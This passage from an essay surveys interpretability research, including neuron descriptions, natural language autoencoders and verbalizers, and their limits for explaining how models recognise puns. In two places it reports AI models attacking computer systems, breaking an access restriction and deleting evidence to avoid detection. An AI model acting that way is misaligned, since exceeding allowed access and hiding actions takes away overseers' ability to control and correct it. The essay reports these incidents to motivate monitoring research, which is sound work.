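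Goodfire's researchers are much more optimistic about decomposition. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied single neurons in a large open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text.

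Random text is an easy comparison for a description such as "responds to Colorado", because few random passages will mention Colorado. A description such as "responds to puns" would need a harder test, with altered puns and absurd sentences among the passages. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but recalls that researchers originally wanted to use interpretability to predict what models would do in new situations. A new joke is one such situation. Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how neurons for phones, crime and batteries combine into a pun, which is Yudkowsky's complaint about the Transluce summaries.

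On this evidence, the parts of a pun look easier to isolate than the ability to joke. Researchers can already find and change features for topics and word senses, but nobody has shown that the step from representing two senses to recognizing a pun uses the same components, or even the same arrangement of components, across different jokes.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

The largest laboratories have moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these interact. It now gives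 more attention to work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey concludes, for practical reasons, that tools for inspecting a model's activations directly have become more urgent. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

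After this change, the best-equipped teams are unlikely to spend years studying how a model understands a joke. They chose their work for its practical value, so their choice isn't evidence that the question has no answer. The update also leaves room for basic research on how models think. If models write out fewer of their steps, readers will learn even less from a joke's final text about how the model came up with it, and examining the model's internals will become more useful.

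### Turning activations into text

The main new tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a written description, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training makes the error

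‖h − R(V(h))‖²

as small as possible. Nothing in this formula rewards clear or true descriptions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

Auditors already use these tools. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke through a restriction on its access and then removed the evidence. The verbalizer described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

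Verbalizers have a clear advantage for studying jokes because their descriptions can be as long as needed. A verbalizer could produce "a phone treated as a criminal, with a play on battery", while the Jacobian lens can only return single vocabulary entries such as "pun" or "electricity". An improved version, the J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*), finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it also returns only single entries.

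*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes a middle course by scoring particular phrases against an activation. A researcher could use it to compare "visiting a doctor" with "visiting a lover" at each word of Raskin's doctor joke. To check a ranking, the paper keeps the list of phrases fixed and swaps in an activation from another text. If the ranking doesn't change, it came from the list, not the model.

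However, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) produced this failure in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right answers. The two halves of the autoencoder consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

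Jokes add another problem because the verbalizer is a language model and can interpret them itself. Suppose the activation at the end of the iPhone sentence contains only the words "iPhone", "arrested", "charged" and "battery". The verbalizer could recover those words, detect the pun and write that the model under study is thinking about wordplay, even though that model had not detected the pun.

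*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. Its system first reconstructs the original text from the activation, and then a separate model answers questions about that text. The system recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest earlier method. But if the original text were a pun, the reconstruction would contain the joke, and the second model could explain it without any help from the first.

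These tools are also poorly suited to the 2006 criterion. A verbalizer describes everything in ordinary English, so it will tend to present even an unfamiliar process in familiar terms. Astral Codex Ten similarly objects that the interpreter is itself a black box and won't teach anyone how cognition works. A verbalizer's output may show that a model has detected a pun, but the steps the model used to detect it would remain hidden in both networks.

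Descriptions of this kind are therefore most useful for suggesting experiments. A researcher could change only the claim about wordplay in the verbalizer's description of the iPhone joke, so that it described a strange news report. The reconstructor would turn both versions into activations, and the researcher would add the difference between them, a direction, to the model's activations at "battery" and the words that follow. If the model then stopped grouping the sentence with other puns but could still name both meanings of "battery" when asked, the direction would affect joke recognition and not just knowledge of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several open models, so researchers outside the large laboratories could try this now.
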